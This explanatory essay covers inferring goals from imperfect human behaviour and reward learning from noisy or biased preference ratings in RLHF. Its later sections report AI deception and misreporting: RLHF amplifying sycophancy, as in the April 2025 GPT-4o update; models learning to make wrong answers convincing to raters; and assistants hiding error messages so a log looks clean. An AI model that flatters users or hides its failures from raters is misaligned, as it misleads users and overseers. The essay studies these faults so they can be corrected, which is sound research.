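$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward, where $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that define the true reward and $\tilde{\theta}$ is the inferred set. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the mismatch penalty used in imitation training, applied here to the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ and the behaviour $\tilde{\pi}$ that the error model predicts. Halving the mismatch halves the largest possible average squared error.

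The constant $c$ comes from assuming, roughly, that as the reward changes steadily in one direction, an action that has become less attractive does not become attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this assumption, but the biases they simulated gave results in line with the bound.

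The researchers also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer the position of the landing pad from behaviour like theirs. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers replaced an assumption of near-perfect play with a model of how these people played.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data and a correct error model would together identify a single reward. If their result holds more widely, developers need only a roughly correct error model. They still have to get that model from a source other than the behaviour.

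### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

In narrow domains, designers can supply an error model and a list of possible goals. A list of three gems or five words, for example, excludes the goal of making exactly the observed moves, mistakes included. Christiano accepts that a simple error model works for tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly sensibly and have few possible goals. He doubts that this approach extends to designing a city or running a company.

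Some behaviour may be better evidence of a person's goal than the rest. Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea that people's choices reflect their values better after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. Bob's considered decision about smoking might therefore be better evidence of what he wants than his next cigarette. People also comment on their own actions, as when the adult in the infant experiment said "Whoops!" But comments and considered choices are behaviour too, and using them as evidence requires assuming that "Whoops!" marks a mistake, or that reflection brings people closer to what they want.

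Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and don't think that needing them makes it hopeless to infer goals. People constantly judge what others want and where others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

Language models may learn many of these assumptions from human writing, which is full of judgements about what people were trying to do. This could explain why models' inferences from human choices agree so closely with people's own. If so, imitation training might provide part of the missing error model, but models might also learn the mistakes people make when judging each other's goals.

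In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a more principled assumption, resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Developers then don't need a complete list of human biases, because many biases follow from these limits. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. The assumption also makes it implausible that someone who plays chess like a beginner is trying to lose by using a beginner's reasoning in reverse.

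Accounting for mental effort doesn't exclude every absurd explanation, because someone whose only goal was to make the exact moves observed would need hardly any effort to choose them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that goals need restrictions too, since otherwise a person could value whatever sequence of actions they happened to take.

### Is there always a settled preference to find?

All these methods assume that the person had a definite preference before choosing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this is always true. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, sometimes only when a choice comes up, and that some values have no common scale. For example, a person might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not consider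 the two equally good.

The Boltzmann model can't represent a person who has no fixed preference. If someone chose to stay in 70% of cases that set freedom against security, the model would infer a mild preference for staying and treat the other 30% as mistakes. But the person might be weighing freedom against security afresh each time, in which case the 30% wouldn't be mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

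People would recognise some of their own mistakes at once, such as dropping a block or spelling "paer". But when a person's preference depends on how the choice comes up, observers have to decide which circumstances should count before they can call one answer the intended target. Christiano raises a similar possibility, that progress in cognitive science will show that the question of what a person really wants is poorly defined.

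Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, compares those standards as far as possible, and then decides. A program built this way could leave some options unranked and tell the user that the choice is hard. They also think an AI assistant should follow standards for what a good assistant does, rather than simply aim to satisfy its user's preferences. The people affected would have to agree on those standards.

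## What do preference ratings reveal when the raters make mistakes?

Developers who train chatbots on human judgements have to use imperfect choices to infer what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that seems better. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to many of these choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, so training also rewards answers whose scores are mistakenly high.

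### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, the probability that a rater picks $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the reward model is also trained by imitation, learning to predict which answer raters pick. If they pick A over B 90% of the time, the fitted gap between the two scores is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$.

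The formula is the Boltzmann model with $\beta$ fixed at 1, so it also assumes that mistakes are random and serious ones are rare.

Suppose raters also click the wrong button 20% of the time, however different the answers are. A now wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, and the fitted gap falls to 1.05. A still scores higher than B, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Developers who know the flip rate can recover the original 90% win rate, since (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9.

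| True win rate | True gap | Win rate with 20% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Flipped ratings shrink the largest score gaps most. Even a perfect answer beats a terrible one at most 80% of the time, so the fitted gap for a pair never exceeds 1.39. A reward model trained on these ratings would rank the answers correctly but understate how bad the worst ones are.

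The 74% alone doesn't reveal the flip rate, because a weaker preference without any misclicks would look the same.

### Training on noisy ratings

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built the correction for flips into training. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. If $L(a,b)$ is its usual loss when the data record that $a$ beat $b$, and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, the corrected loss is

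$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(a,b) - \varepsilon\,L(b,a)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over many flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the clean data. But at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, training needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons to do as well as it would on clean data. That is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

In one experiment, researchers trained a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which they had reversed. Ordinary DPO earned an average reward of 0.88, while a version corrected for the reversals earned 0.99, the same as training on clean data. Applying the correction to a reward model raised the result from 0.78 to 0.94. The test favoured the correction because the reversals were random and the researchers knew how many there were. On conversations from Anthropic,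 where they assumed a reversal rate of 10%, the corrected method improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

Real raters probably make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison while it learns the reward. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also allows flips in one direction to be more common than flips in the other.

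The newest results suggest there may be little left to gain on purely random label flips. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) had a relative error of 0.285 with 20% of labels flipped and 0.612 with 40%, compared with 0.289 and 0.634 for a rival robust method. According to the paper, ordinary DPO can already learn the right direction when flips are unrelated to the content of the answers. In that case, robust methods improve only the scale, as in the example with A and B.

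### How often do raters disagree?

In *TaP* (2025), people judged 300 pairs of answers and agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, above the 60% to 75% the paper gives for comparison. If every pair had one correct judgment and raters erred independently, 80% agreement would mean each rater was wrong about 11% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.8), and 60% agreement would mean about 28%.

Raters also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares pairs of ratings that the same person gave to answers to similar prompts. The typical rater's scores were at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the prompts were not identical.

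Agreement rates can't detect mistakes that raters share. Two people who both fall for a confident wrong answer will agree perfectly.

### When raters share a bias

Suppose raters who considered only quality would pick a concise answer over a padded one 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.41. If a preference for length adds 0.8 to the padded answer's score, the gap becomes −0.39 and raters pick the concise answer only 40% of the time. With ten ratings, the concise answer would still get a majority about 17% of the time. With thousands of ratings, it almost never would, so more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

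Correcting for random flips makes this worse because it widens the padded answer's lead. A developer who assumes a 20% flip rate would adjust the 40% to (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 33%.

Raters seem to favour length. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), they chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets. They may have been right to do so, since longer answers may contain more useful information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers written to isolate features such as length. Reward models, which are trained to predict preferences, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of these tests. They can therefore exaggerate a bias in their data, or pick up one that raters don't show when the feature is isolated.

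*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and still found biases towards length, overconfidence and agreeing with the user. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether an answer's style resembled a particular model's.

### Agreement that pleases the rater

A chatbot is sycophantic when it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when ratings cause this. They assume unlimited data, so no error comes from having too few ratings, and compare answers that agree with the false belief to answers that correct it. If the Bradley-Terry formula accurately describes the raters, agreeing answers get a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds that raters prefer them are above zero.

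Agreement can be favored over most corrections and still score lower on average. Suppose raters prefer agreement to an ordinary correction 55% of the time, but one correction in ten is so good that they prefer agreement to it only 5% of the time. The average log-odds in favor of agreement are 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−2.94) = −0.11, so corrections score higher on average.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. In the idealised form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $k$ measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 62% of the time, that answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the alternative's. A chatbot that agreed in 30%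 of its answers before training would agree in 76% of them at $k = 4$, and in more than 98% at $k = 10$.

For each of many prompts containing a false belief, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

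*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because comparisons can't capture the difference between a better answer and a more agreeable one. More data from the same raters wouldn't remove it. But the results from Shapira and colleagues imply that comparisons from raters who reliably rewarded corrections would produce a reward model that did so too.

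#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

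Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the training, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in that data.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since someone with a false belief is likely to favour the answer that agrees with it. Users who give thumbs-up ratings are rating answers to their own prompts. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

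### Do chatbots learn to mislead raters?

Someone with only a few minutes to rate an answer that is hard to check may have to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training exploits this. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

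| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and misled people far less.

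In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique published by ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. It cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and it never gave the reward model the passages at all. As a result, training could not reward answers for being correct and instead rewarded whatever sounded right.

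Chandna and colleagues repeated the setting with general chatbot ratings, supplying the full passages and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retest the other two settings, but they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

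The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence of what can happen when whoever assigns the reward can't check the answer. This may become common as chatbots take on work that people can't easily follow.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who would judge correctly if they saw everything. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

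Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and skipping the program at 0. If the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a skipped program, they will value it at −3. Hiding the failure then gets a better rating than showing it, even though the rater considers a hidden failure worse. Showing the failure would get the better rating only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

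Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault, overjustification, occurs when the assistant wastes effort proving that it did well. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. An assistant might fill the log with details the rater doesn't want, because a suspicious rater would interpret missing details as a sign of failure. The researchers also prove that if what happened determines what the rater sees, and RLHF selects suboptimal behaviour over optimal behaviour, the result must show at least one of these two faults.

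If developers knew what raters believed, they could correct for this by treating each rating as a judgement of what the rater thought had happened and fitting the rewards accordingly. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this method found the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

Even knowing exactly what the rater believes may not be enough to work out what they value. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. From the ratings, we can therefore infer only an average of how much the rater values the two cases, and a reward function that strongly favours hiding errors could fit all the data.

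### Raters who differ for hidden reasons

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college.

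Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants, and 20% gain 20 points. The average benefit is 3.2 points, but an answer with this information loses 80% of comparisons against one without it, so its fitted score is 1.39 lower. A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone when the data omit something that affects people's choices.

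They also prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit instead ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
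|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first, so the ranking depends partly on which other answers the developers happened to include. The raters who prefer A could also manipulate the ranking, since A would come first if they all falsely ranked B last.

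Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data is affecting the ratings. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. When the researchers used the low end of the predicted range as the score, this fell to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method identifies answers that people disagree about, but someone still has to choose how to handle the disagreement, and using the low end in effect lets the raters who liked an answer least decide its score.

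### Could a language model correct for the raters' biases?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people misjudge things, and they can predict some of those misjudgements, so a model might be able to work out what raters failed to notice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes how this might work. It begins with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video the hand seemed to be holding it. If developers knew that those raters believed they were seeing a grasp, they could interpret the approval as approval of grasping.

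Their proposal describes each episode with two lists of numbers. One, $\lambda$, measures the features that were really present, and the other, $\epsilon$, measures the features the rater believed were present. Developers find weights $R$ that explain the ratings, then apply the same weights to what really happened:

$$\text{rating} = \epsilon \cdot R \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = \lambda \cdot R$$

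A capable language model's internal activity would supply $\lambda$. One suggestion for $\epsilon$ is to prompt the same model with something like "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or to use an earlier, less capable version of it. Predicting the labeller instead of the truth is usually a failure, but here it would help developers separate the labeller's judgments from the truth.

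Lang and Forré haven't tested this, and they say the part about simulating the rater is speculative. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the situation internally. Raters also have to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. If they never spot a security flaw, their ratings contain no information about how much they would mind one.

Researchers have tried more limited corrections. Fein and colleagues adjust a reward model's internal activity to remove a chosen bias. This worked for simple biases without making the scores worse overall, but others were harder to remove. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to describe what a reward model wrongly rewards. If the description is "longer answers", the method pads the answers that people rejected and trains the reward model to keep scoring them below the preferred ones. Shapira and colleagues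 suggest reducing the reward when a chatbot agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a chatbot might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

All of these methods need someone to decide what counts as a bias. This is fairly easy when a user is wrong about a fact, because the ratings can be checked against the fact. It is harder when a grieving user wants comfort and a rater prefers the warmer answer to the more informative one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that several answers to a prompt can be acceptable, and that even methods designed for diverse preferences may reduce them to one. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains a model to predict how opinion divides instead of choosing one preferred answer, which preserves the disagreement but doesn't settle which answer a chatbot should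 give.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that developers should model the distortions in each judgement instead of assuming that raters are always equally reliable. It also warns that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly said may be paternalistic. The model learned about bias from human writing, so it may share the raters' blind spots or treat an unpopular preference as a mistake.

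At present the developer usually decides which ratings count as mistakes. OpenAI's published guidelines discourage sycophancy, and the company withdrew the GPT-4o update although users in the trial had seemed to like it. Few people would object in that case, but a developer could use the same power to discard any ratings it disliked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default can suit everyone. Developers could instead show raters how a suspected bias affected their choices and ask whether they want to change them. A rater who had missed an error would probably change the rating, while one who likes detailed answers might not.
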